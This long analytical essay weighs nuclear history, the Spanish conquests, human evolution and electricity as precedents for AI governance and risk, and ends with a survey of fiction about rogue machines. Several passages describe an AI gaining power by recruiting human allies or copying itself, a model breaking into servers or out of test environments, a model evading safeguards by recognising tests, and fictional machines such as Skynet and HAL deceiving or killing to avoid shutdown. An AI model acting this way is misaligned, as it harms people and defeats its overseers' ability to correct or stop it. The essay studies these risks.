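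| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies | A treaty between states also needs national laws that bind companies |
| Range of uses | Weapons and energy, with a fairly clear line between them | Very many, often with the same model | Offers of "peaceful use only" are hard to define |
| Detectability | Tests and large plants give physical signs | Large data centres are visible, but what they are computing is not | Verification and deterrence need access to the sites or good spying |
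| Copying | Every new bomb needs new material | A copy costs almost nothing | Controls must work before weights leak or a developer publishes them |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable event so far | Strict measures have less public support |
| Agreement about the danger | Nobody doubted after 1945 that the bomb could destroy a city | Experts and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is | Negotiators must first agree on what to prevent |

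Some of these differences could shrink. A government could take over its country's leading AI projects, and a catastrophe would make the harm visible. But AI models will probably remain easy to copy because they are software, and this difference most reduces the value of nuclear non-proliferation as a guide. A developer that deletes a model's weights cannot prove that no copy remains, whereas South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its dismantled bombs.

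### Chips as the new uranium

Defenders of the comparison can best answer the problem of copying by pointing to chips, because nobody can train a leading model without a great many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium, by tracking shipments, keeping inventories, and adding features that report each chip's location. Sastry and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Hatz discusses, point out that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they can't control data and algorithms.

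The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that depend on a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are not equivalent to uranium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China despite export controls, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

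The history of uranium both supports and weakens the comparison between controlling nuclear weapons and controlling AI. Ordinary uranium is not scarce, though the article treats nuclear raw materials as if they were. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but Ord notes that this could not last because low-grade ore is so abundant. Bomb-making is hard to copy mainly because enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large, specialised plants. This supports the comparison, because a chip factory is more like an enrichment plant than a mine. But enrichment became easier after the war, when small teams built working centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as the earlier methods.

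Unlike the enriched uranium in a bomb, which has a physical minimum, the computing power needed for a given level of AI has no known minimum. Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed halved every eight months in the years up to 2023. If that continues, a capability that a limit on chips keeps out of reach today will need only one-eighth as many chips in two years. Governments would have to keep tightening the limit or accept that it only delays the spread. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up, and that uranium has no equivalent to the release of trained weights. For these reasons, they borrow the idea of controlling an essential input rather than the nuclear rules themselves.

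### The critics' case

Klyman and Piliero, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agree that chips resemble nuclear material but think little else about nuclear control applies to AI. Their best argument is that civil and military uses can be separated in nuclear technology but not in an AI model. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so the United States can offer nuclear cooperation to nearly 50 countries that agree to limits. An AI model that helps chemists find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

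Klyman and Piliero point out that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. They would therefore control behaviour more than technology. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres at sea without banning any ship, and the Outer Space Treaty makes governments answerable for what their companies do in space. Similar rules for AI could require states to announce large training runs or take responsibility for a catastrophic system built by a company.

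The AI Frontiers article adds that a nuclear bomb's strategic value is all or nothing. Even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas an older AI model is merely less useful than a newer one. The article describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It proposes building instead on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

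The article accepts that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its first owner a lasting advantage. Much of the disagreement arises because Hendrycks and colleagues are comparing the bomb with a future superintelligence, while the critics are mostly comparing it with the AI that companies sell now. Both could be right about the kind of AI they have in mind. Rules modelled on aviation might suit a medical chatbot but be useless against a project that could overturn the balance of power.

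*Today's AI Threat*, a critique from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI with nuclear winter, the prolonged cold that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Nuclear winter would do harm through failed harvests and other effects that are difficult to foresee. Similarly, disinformation and polarisation may combine to damage a society gradually. The article warns that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The nuclear winter comparison is useful for harms that build up slowly, but AI could also cause sudden harm, for example through a break-in at a power grid.

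Gibbons thinks that previous writers comparing AI to nuclear weapons have neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project. Under US command and control, the president alone can order a nuclear first strike. Polls find most Americans uncomfortable with that power, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. AI companies could likewise require more than one person to approve the release of a powerful model.

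The comparison with nuclear safety has attracted people inside the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases of leading models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Hatz found that studies of domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear regulation. One principle they take from it is affirmative safety, which requires developers to show that a risk is below a set limit before they go ahead, rather than requiring regulators to prove that it is above the limit.

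Redundancy is harder to transfer to AI. If a reactor has three barriers that fail independently, each once in 100 emergencies, all three fail together once in a million. But if a common cause, such as a flood, disables all three once in 1,000 emergencies, joint failure is about 1,000 times more likely. Engineers can look for floods because they know what a reactor does when its cooling stops. A capable AI model might get past several safeguards for the same reason, for example because it recognises when people are testing it, and developers have no theory for working out how many such common causes there are. The nuclear comparison is therefore a reason to demand evidence of safety, but it does not show that such evidence is available.

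### What defenders reply

Hatz replies that the critics attack only one use of the comparison, copying a nuclear policy or institution directly. The studies in the review use it in other ways, some of which benefit from the differences between nuclear technology and AI. For example, asking why the IAEA can account for plutonium shows what AI inspectors would lack, and suggests that they could focus on chips.

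Nuclear history can supply concepts and widen the debate about AI even if the two cases are not very alike, because neither use involves prediction. Cautionary lessons depend more on similarity. Expecting a policy to fail because it failed before is as much an argument from analogy as expecting it to work because it worked before. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if whatever caused it is also present in the AI case. Lessons drawn from differences are safer because they don't require any likeness between bombs and AI. For example, if weighing plutonium works as a control because plutonium has mass, it cannot work for a model's weights, which have none.

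Ord defends the comparison more modestly. He likens the history of the bomb's making to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which may point out dangers but is not a map. The bomb also has an advantage over most historical examples, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one and historians can compare their results. Its history is therefore better evidence about what slows a secret project than about treaties, since there was only one Baruch Plan.

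### One project, opposite advice

The conclusion drawn from the Manhattan Project can depend heavily on who is drawing it. The congressional commission of 2024 took the project as a model for racing to advanced AI. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition in AI "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which Wright's department promises an American victory.

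Other writers draw different lessons from the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that its real lesson is the importance of talent and steady research funding. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) focuses on scientists' influence and their responsibility for what they build. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, calls for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to deal with the dangers of AI, while an earlier Common Dreams article argues that a second such project might lead to catastrophe. Campaigners for international control look to what followed the project. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws on the Baruch Plan and on the superpowers' later arms treaties, which showed that rivals could cooperate when their survival was at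 stake.

These conclusions rest on different parts of the story. The project shows that a government can achieve a huge technical goal quickly if it commits enough people and money. At its peak the work took about 0.4% of American national income, and the United States spent more than 100 times as much in the last three years as in the three years before. That supports both Scott and the commission, because money and organisation could serve either purpose. The project's success does not show that winning the race would make the winner safe.

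The race to build the atomic bomb does little to support a race to build advanced AI. American scientists feared a German bomb, but their government did surprisingly little spying on the German programme, which never came close to producing one. By late 1944 there was good evidence of this, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but hardly anyone followed him. Once the United States had the bomb, its monopoly lasted four years. Anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AI would have to show that the rival is close, that the lead would last, and that the project could stop if the reason for it disappeared.

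Hendrycks and colleagues, who use nuclear history more than almost anyone, reject the commission's proposal. They say it would produce a desert compound full of chips, which satellites could easily see, and that many of its staff would be Chinese citizens because so many of the best researchers are Chinese. They argue that China would not wait for such a project to succeed. An AI project in peacetime could start a war, whereas the Manhattan Project could stay hidden and out of its enemies' reach, and the United States was already at war with Germany.

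### Whether agreement needs a disaster

The bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* quotes Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before people have to decide how to govern them. Klyman and Piliero end by hoping that policymakers will regulate AI without first going through a similar catastrophe.

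A paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that only a major crisis will bring governments to coordinate on AI. Garton Ash calls this too optimistic. He thinks even an "AI Hiroshima" might fail to unite people, because companies compete for profit and the United States and China compete for power.

The nuclear record partly supports him. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan within a year, but the plan failed. An arms race followed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only 23 years after the bombing. The most productive moment for arms control was probably the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, in which no nuclear weapon exploded. Within a year the superpowers had set up a direct line between their leaders and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The crisis frightened both sides, and neither could wholly blame the other for it. It did more for arms control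 than one side's destruction of two cities had done.

Countries have sometimes agreed on nuclear controls before any harm occurred. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there, although agreement was easier because neither superpower badly wanted to. Garton Ash notes that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies have called for a deliberate slowdown, after a series of incidents that were alarming but far from catastrophic.

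Much would depend on the kind of disaster. An attack traced to one country's AI might unite other countries against that country instead of against the danger, and a slow failure with disputed causes might persuade nobody. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals are considered seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis. Such openings are short, so a workable plan has to be ready. The physicist Niels Bohr was urging Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control in 1944, a year before Hiroshima, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report appeared only seven months after it. To make use of an AI crisis, governments would need to work out beforehand how to count chips, inspect data centres and share the benefits.

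## Conquest, human evolution and ordinary technologies as rival precedents

Nuclear history is mostly a guide to what governments might do about AI. People use other precedents to judge what AI itself might do, and the choice of precedent usually settles most of the answer. Those who think an AI system could seize power point to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, and those who think training could give it unwanted aims point to human evolution. Others expect neither and compare AI with electricity.

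### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set out the argument from conquest in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He cites the three men, whose technology was far from godlike, as evidence that an AI system starting out in one laboratory, with almost no money or equipment, could overpower everyone else without the godlike technology many people assume it would need.

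Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In August 1521 he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had been a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

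Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and quarrels internally. Its technology and cunning need only be somewhat better than its opponents'. He infers that a takeover by an AI system with modest advantages is less implausible than people think, but adds that three cases prove nothing about AI.

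The figure of 500 men is misleading, because most of the army that took Tenochtitlan was not Spanish. In May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. In *Native conquistadors*, published by Oxford University Press in 2021, the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. According to a summary of the historian Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary role.

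Kokotajlo accepts this in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes a takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory wins allies for the next battle. An AI system might gain power in the same way, by helping one group of people against another. Carballo's account also suggests why people might agree to a bargain that ruins them. Aztec rulers taxed the cities they conquered but mostly left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. A government that let an AI system run its army to beat a rival could misjudge just as badly what it was giving away. But the more the allies mattered, the weaker the conquest is as evidence that a small force can overcome a united society.

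### Smallpox and ships

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Kokotajlo's essay, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two other sons then fought a war for the throne. In Mexico, smallpox spread in 1520, between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlan and his return. Europeans had some immunity to it. In most of Africa, where they had no such advantage, they conquered little until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. If disease was decisive, the conquests are little evidence of what cunning can achieve, and the lesson for AI is to worry about engineered pandemics.

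Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also argued that if a force took over a region 10,000 times its size after disease had cut the region's strength by 90%, it still beat an opponent 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because nobody is left to give or carry out orders. He later put Aztec deaths at about 40%, which makes total collapse less likely, though many survivors were blind, ill or starving. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat "in times of chaos", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

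The timing supports Kokotajlo's argument more strongly in Mexico than in Peru. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala before the epidemic, whereas Pizarro arrived in an empire that smallpox and civil war had already broken up. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists technology, local alliances, disease and civil war as factors Pizarro's men exploited. The civil war only slightly weakens the comparison, since societies are often divided and an AI system could wait for a crisis.

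In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) attributes the Spanish victory over the Aztecs mainly to technology. She thinks disease was not decisive, because it weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as the Aztecs. Horses and steel armour made the Spaniards almost unbeatable on open ground, and their threat to burn villages kept allies loyal. Above all, they had ships to bring reinforcements. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Cortés lost between 400 and 600 men when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan, yet by late April 1521 he had more than 900 men and 86 horses. These reinforcements count against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors won more or less without support from home.

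Townsend also doubts Cortés's claim to the king of Spain that he ruled Tenochtitlan for months through a captive emperor. Cortés had a legal reason to make this claim, because the king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that his men won in a just war. Cortés probably arrested the emperor in April 1520, when a rival Spanish force landed to seize Cortés himself. He may therefore have invented one of the feats that make him look so cunning.

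An AI system couldn't get reinforcements by ship, but it could get them by copying itself onto more computers. The history of sixteenth-century Mexico isn't evidence about whether it could do that against its owners' wishes, because that depends on computer security.

Kokotajlo's sample also contains only conquerors who won. He denies choosing cases to suit his argument, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and says he predicted that a third example would turn up before he found Albuquerque. But he was looking for another successful conqueror. When someone asked him about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four reached Mexico City, eight years later. In Chile the Mapuche learned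 to fight on horseback, and from 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of nearly all their towns south of the Biobío river.

Three successful conquests by small forces refute the claim that a takeover always needs overwhelming force. They do not show how often small forces succeed, or that an AI system would have a motive to try, as Cortés did in wanting gold and land. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay, lists the failure of AI alignment among the comparison's assumptions.

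### Russell's gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws a comparison from evolution rather than conquest. Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, which lived about ten million years ago. Humans became far more capable, and the gorillas' future now depends on what people decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

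Gorillas declined because people cleared forest for farms and hunted for meat, not because anyone set out to subdue them. Their recovery has also depended on human decisions. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa fell to about 250 in the early 1980s and had risen to 604 by 2016, largely because people paid for rangers and vets.

Russell's comparison is good support for the view that a less capable species can end up at the mercy of a more capable one, but it doesn't show that the more capable one will be cruel or careless. Greater capability doesn't always bring control, either, since rats flourish in cities where people have been trying to kill them for centuries. And gorillas did not design humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI system and whether to run it. Russell's own remedy depends on this difference. He wants developers to build machines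 that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them.

### Contraception and the aims of trained systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can choose a machine's aims at all with present methods, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue this by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it gave people a taste for sugar and a desire for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes as widely as possible. In the conditions of the time, those desires led to surviving children. People still have them, but can now use calorie-free sweeteners and contraception to satisfy them without taking in calories or having children. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average.

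Developers train an AI model by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process can turn out the way human evolution did. Many different aims would lead to good scores during training, so developers can't tell from the scores which of them the model has acquired. The difference would show only when the model had options that it lacked in training, just as the contraceptive pill gave people an option that their ancestors lacked.

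Soares and others have also used evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that leaves its developers' safety methods behind. Over a few thousand generations, human abilities advanced far faster than human genes changed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this leap had a cause with no counterpart in AI. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Once people could teach one another, knowledge began to accumulate. AI training has no such loss to eliminate, because it stores what the model learns directly in the weights, and the model starts from the accumulated writings of humanity.

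Natural selection and AI training work very differently. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Genes cannot specify each connection, so selection shapes the connections only indirectly, whereas training adjusts every weight in a model.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard would rule out most reasoning from past cases, since hardly any past case shares its exact mechanism with AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to rule out all comparisons with evolution. But a difference in the mechanism that produced the leap is exactly what people applying Bartha's test should look for, and perhaps many of the arguments that Pope's standard would rule out deserve to be ruled out. A better reply is that chimpanzees, whales and songbirds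 also learn from one another, so culture alone cannot explain why only humans leapt ahead. If the exact cause is unknown, nobody can be sure that AI has no equivalent.

Pope's objection to sudden leaps does not apply to the argument from contraception, which holds however fast the change happens. In an earlier essay, he suggested comparing the way an AI acquires aims to the upbringing of a single person instead. The brain rewards a child for food, warmth and company, and the child usually grows up to value them. Other critics add that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have favoured caring about it, whereas a developer can describe the intended aim to a model that understands the description. But a model could understand an aim without having it, just as many people understand genetic fitness without wanting more children.

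Experiments now provide better evidence than either comparison. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same score during training. This shows, without relying on evolution, that training can produce an aim nobody chose. The mistake became much rarer once the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. They could make this change because they knew what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that with a superintelligence, people would find out too late.

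### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparisons with conquerors and species start from a mistaken premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people can and should keep under control. They still consider it important. In the long run, they expect AI to automate most of today's mental work, much as industrialization automated physical work, while people move into other jobs, many of which would consist of controlling AI.

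*AI as Normal Technology* mainly predicts that AI's effects on society will take decades to unfold. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few people start using them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of the first stage and an AI code editor as an example of the second, with a "big gap" in between.

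Factories took decades to get much out of electricity, as the economist Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Owners who swapped the steam engine for one large motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

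The best evidence on how far AI has spread partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. Only 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in any part of their business. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 2% reported cutting jobs because of AI. However, reaching 18% about three years after ChatGPT's release looks fast beside electricity, which took 17 years to reach 5%. The comparison is rough because the AI figure is a share of firms and the electricity figure is a share of power. The survey also ended before most of the events of 2026.

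AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and two others who wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides thought AI might match the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs that test, verified that an OpenAI model had scored 100% on it, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

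Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such news should not count against them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment. They can also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which was remarkably accurate about the AI of 2026 but, as he has conceded, largely wrong about its social effects.

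The guide's claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, has held up less well. OpenAI had not yet released the model that broke into Hugging Face's servers. As Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, this was a failure of ordinary computer security, and ordinary measures ended it. But their advice to worry less about the speed of development and more about deployment would have drawn attention away from the stage at which the break-in happened.

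*AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference that AI is normal because its effects are gradual, since a technology can spread gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike any before it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that the result will remove the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system cannot remove obstacles such as laws, habits and a lack of real-world data by redesigning itself.

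### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn described the underlying difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, is deciding whether to go. His chance of benefiting is 10% if he is classed with Englishmen and 90% if he is classed with people who have tuberculosis, and both figures may be accurate.

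The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. Advanced AI has no past cases, so any comparison must use a wider class, and choosing one requires deciding which features matter. Anyone who classes AI as a "new tool" or as a "newcomer with better technology" has already decided whether it has important aims of its own.

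The estimate depends heavily on how much weight each class gets. Suppose the conquest class gives a 50% chance that people lose control of their society, and the technology class gives 0.1%. Putting 10% weight on conquest and the rest on technology gives a combined chance of about 5%. With 1% weight on conquest, the chance is about 0.6%, and with 30% it is about 15%. These figures are invented, but changing the weights would affect the result much more than further research on Cortés would.

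| Precedent | Assumption about AI's aims | Prediction | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | It wants power, or something that power would help it get | A system with modest advantages could take over with human allies | AI gets people to hand it authority against their own interests |
| Human evolution | It has aims, but not the ones its trainers chose | Its aims become visible when it has new options | The same unassigned aim appears across many tasks and survives retraining |
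| Electricity | It has no important aims of its own | Effects take decades and ordinary controls work | Use spreads slowly while abilities grow, and ordinary fixes cure failures |

The precedents conflict less than their supporters' disagreements suggest, because they address different questions. Evolution concerns where a system's aims come from, conquest concerns what a system with such aims could achieve, and electricity concerns how quickly people put a technology to use. All three could be right about different periods. In their joint statement, both camps come close to this view. They agree that AI is a normal technology until it can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and that the normal-technology view would have failed if people built and deployed such a system within a decade. They dispute how soon that will happen. At the time, the three *AI 2027*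 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Evidence about aims could arrive sooner. A model might break out of a test environment to complete the task people gave it, or because of an aim nobody gave it. Investigators can distinguish the two by changing the task. If the break-outs stop, the aim probably came from the task. If the model keeps trying to get out whatever task it is given, the comparison with evolution becomes much stronger.

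The predictions drawn from conquest and electricity are most clearly opposed on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Kokotajlo's argument requires an AI that can win allies who will later regret helping it, as the Tlaxcalans did after helping Cortés. Researchers can test this with volunteers and small stakes, long before anyone could give an AI control of an army.

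## Rogue and over-obedient machines in fiction

When many people hear about dangerous AI, they first think of machines from novels, plays and films. These stories differ in what goes wrong. In some, the machines rebel against their makers. In others, they obey too literally, have orders they cannot reconcile, or hold powers that nobody can take back.

### What goes wrong in the stories

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is an early and famous story of rebellion. A student brings a creature to life and runs away from it in horror. Other people drive it away. It kills the student's young brother, then offers to leave humanity alone if its maker gives it a companion. He starts to make one but destroys it, and the creature kills his best friend and his bride.

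Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". A factory makes artificial workers, which take over all human labour, and people stop having children. Governments arm the robots and use them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory secretly makes some of them more like people, and the robots then revolt and leave only one man alive. In the *Terminator* films, the United States gives a computer network called Skynet control of its nuclear weapons. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it launches missiles at Russia so that Russia will strike back and kill them. Better treatment might have prevented the killings in *Frankenstein* and perhaps the revolt in *R.U.R.*, but nobody mistreats Skynet before they try to switch it off.

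In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), the danger is obedience. A boy alone in his master's house orders a broom to fetch water for a bath. It does, but he has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, both halves carry water, and the house floods until the master returns. Rushkoff's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1998) describes the Disney version, in which Mickey Mouse chops the broom into hundreds of pieces and each piece becomes another broom.

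In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), an inventor who has seen a terrible war builds robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots take over all work. They forbid driving, sport, sharp tools and anything else that might hurt someone, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The inventor cannot stop them because he designed them so that nobody could interfere with their purpose.

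In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote alongside the 1968 film, the computer HAL 9000 has conflicting orders to report accurately to the crew and to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL, it takes this as a threat to the mission and starts killing the crew.

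In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the problem begins when the United States delegates sole control of its missiles to a computer, sealed inside a mountain so that no enemy or panicking general can interfere. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The combined machine then takes control of the world because its job is to prevent war.

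The groups overlap, because Skynet also has powers that people delegated to it and HAL fights to avoid being disconnected. Grouping the stories is still useful because their plots call for different precautions. Frankenstein needed to look after what he had made, the apprentice needed a way to stop the broom, and HAL's controllers needed to decide which of its orders took priority.

### Wiener and the apprentice

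The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used Goethe's story to explain an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. He cited programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could clearly beat their programmer, sometimes with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

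Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they might understand it too late. This can happen if a machine is faster than its operators, even if it isn't more intelligent. In the story, the master comes home in time to save the boy. Wiener wrote that if the boy had been forced to search his master's books for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

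His second example has no magic in it. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and goes bankrupt because he learns only after six months that he should have stopped it. The two cases fail at different points. People can prevent harm only if

time to notice the problem + time to stop the machine < time until the harm is done.

The apprentice notices the problem immediately but doesn't know how to stop the broom, so an off switch would have saved him. It would not have helped the factory owner, who could stop production in a moment but notices the problem too late. Wiener compared the owner's kind of problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because they get no information about their body's position.

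If people cannot intervene in time, they depend entirely on having given the machine the right goal. Wiener therefore wanted them to make sure beforehand that the goal was what they truly wanted, not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules counted points but not the country's survival, the machine might win on points even though the country was destroyed.

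This is a sound use of a story because the argument doesn't depend on it. The bottle factory example is enough to support the conclusion, since it includes an incomplete goal, a fast process and a slow supervisor. Wiener was less careful with his other tales. He cited the fisherman and the genie as another case of magic that follows instructions literally, but that genie obeys nobody and intends to kill the man who freed it.

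He also doubted that a servant could be both highly intelligent and completely obedient, noting that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. On this view, a more intelligent broom would not necessarily be safer.

### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns about superintelligence, but he objects when listeners bring up *The Terminator*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that a story is a poor starting point even for people who know it is fictional.

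Writers choose events that will hold an audience. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more likely than a human victory over robot soldiers. One could correct for that bias, but a story also has to settle every detail. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Forecasters can assign probabilities to different possibilities in this way, and they can also admit that they don't know.

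He adds that most of the work in answering an open question is finding the possibilities worth considering. Suppose a detailed scenario is one of about 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities. Each "bit" of evidence doubles its odds, so 98 bits would raise them from about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 to 4, or 20%. Five more bits would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario a serious candidate. Someone who asks whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that stage because the scenario came from a scriptwriter.

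A film can affect people's judgement even if they do not believe it. Yudkowsky describes people who hear about a very intelligent AI and ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. He writes, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." He once made the same mistake in an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent. Someone mentioned an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware.

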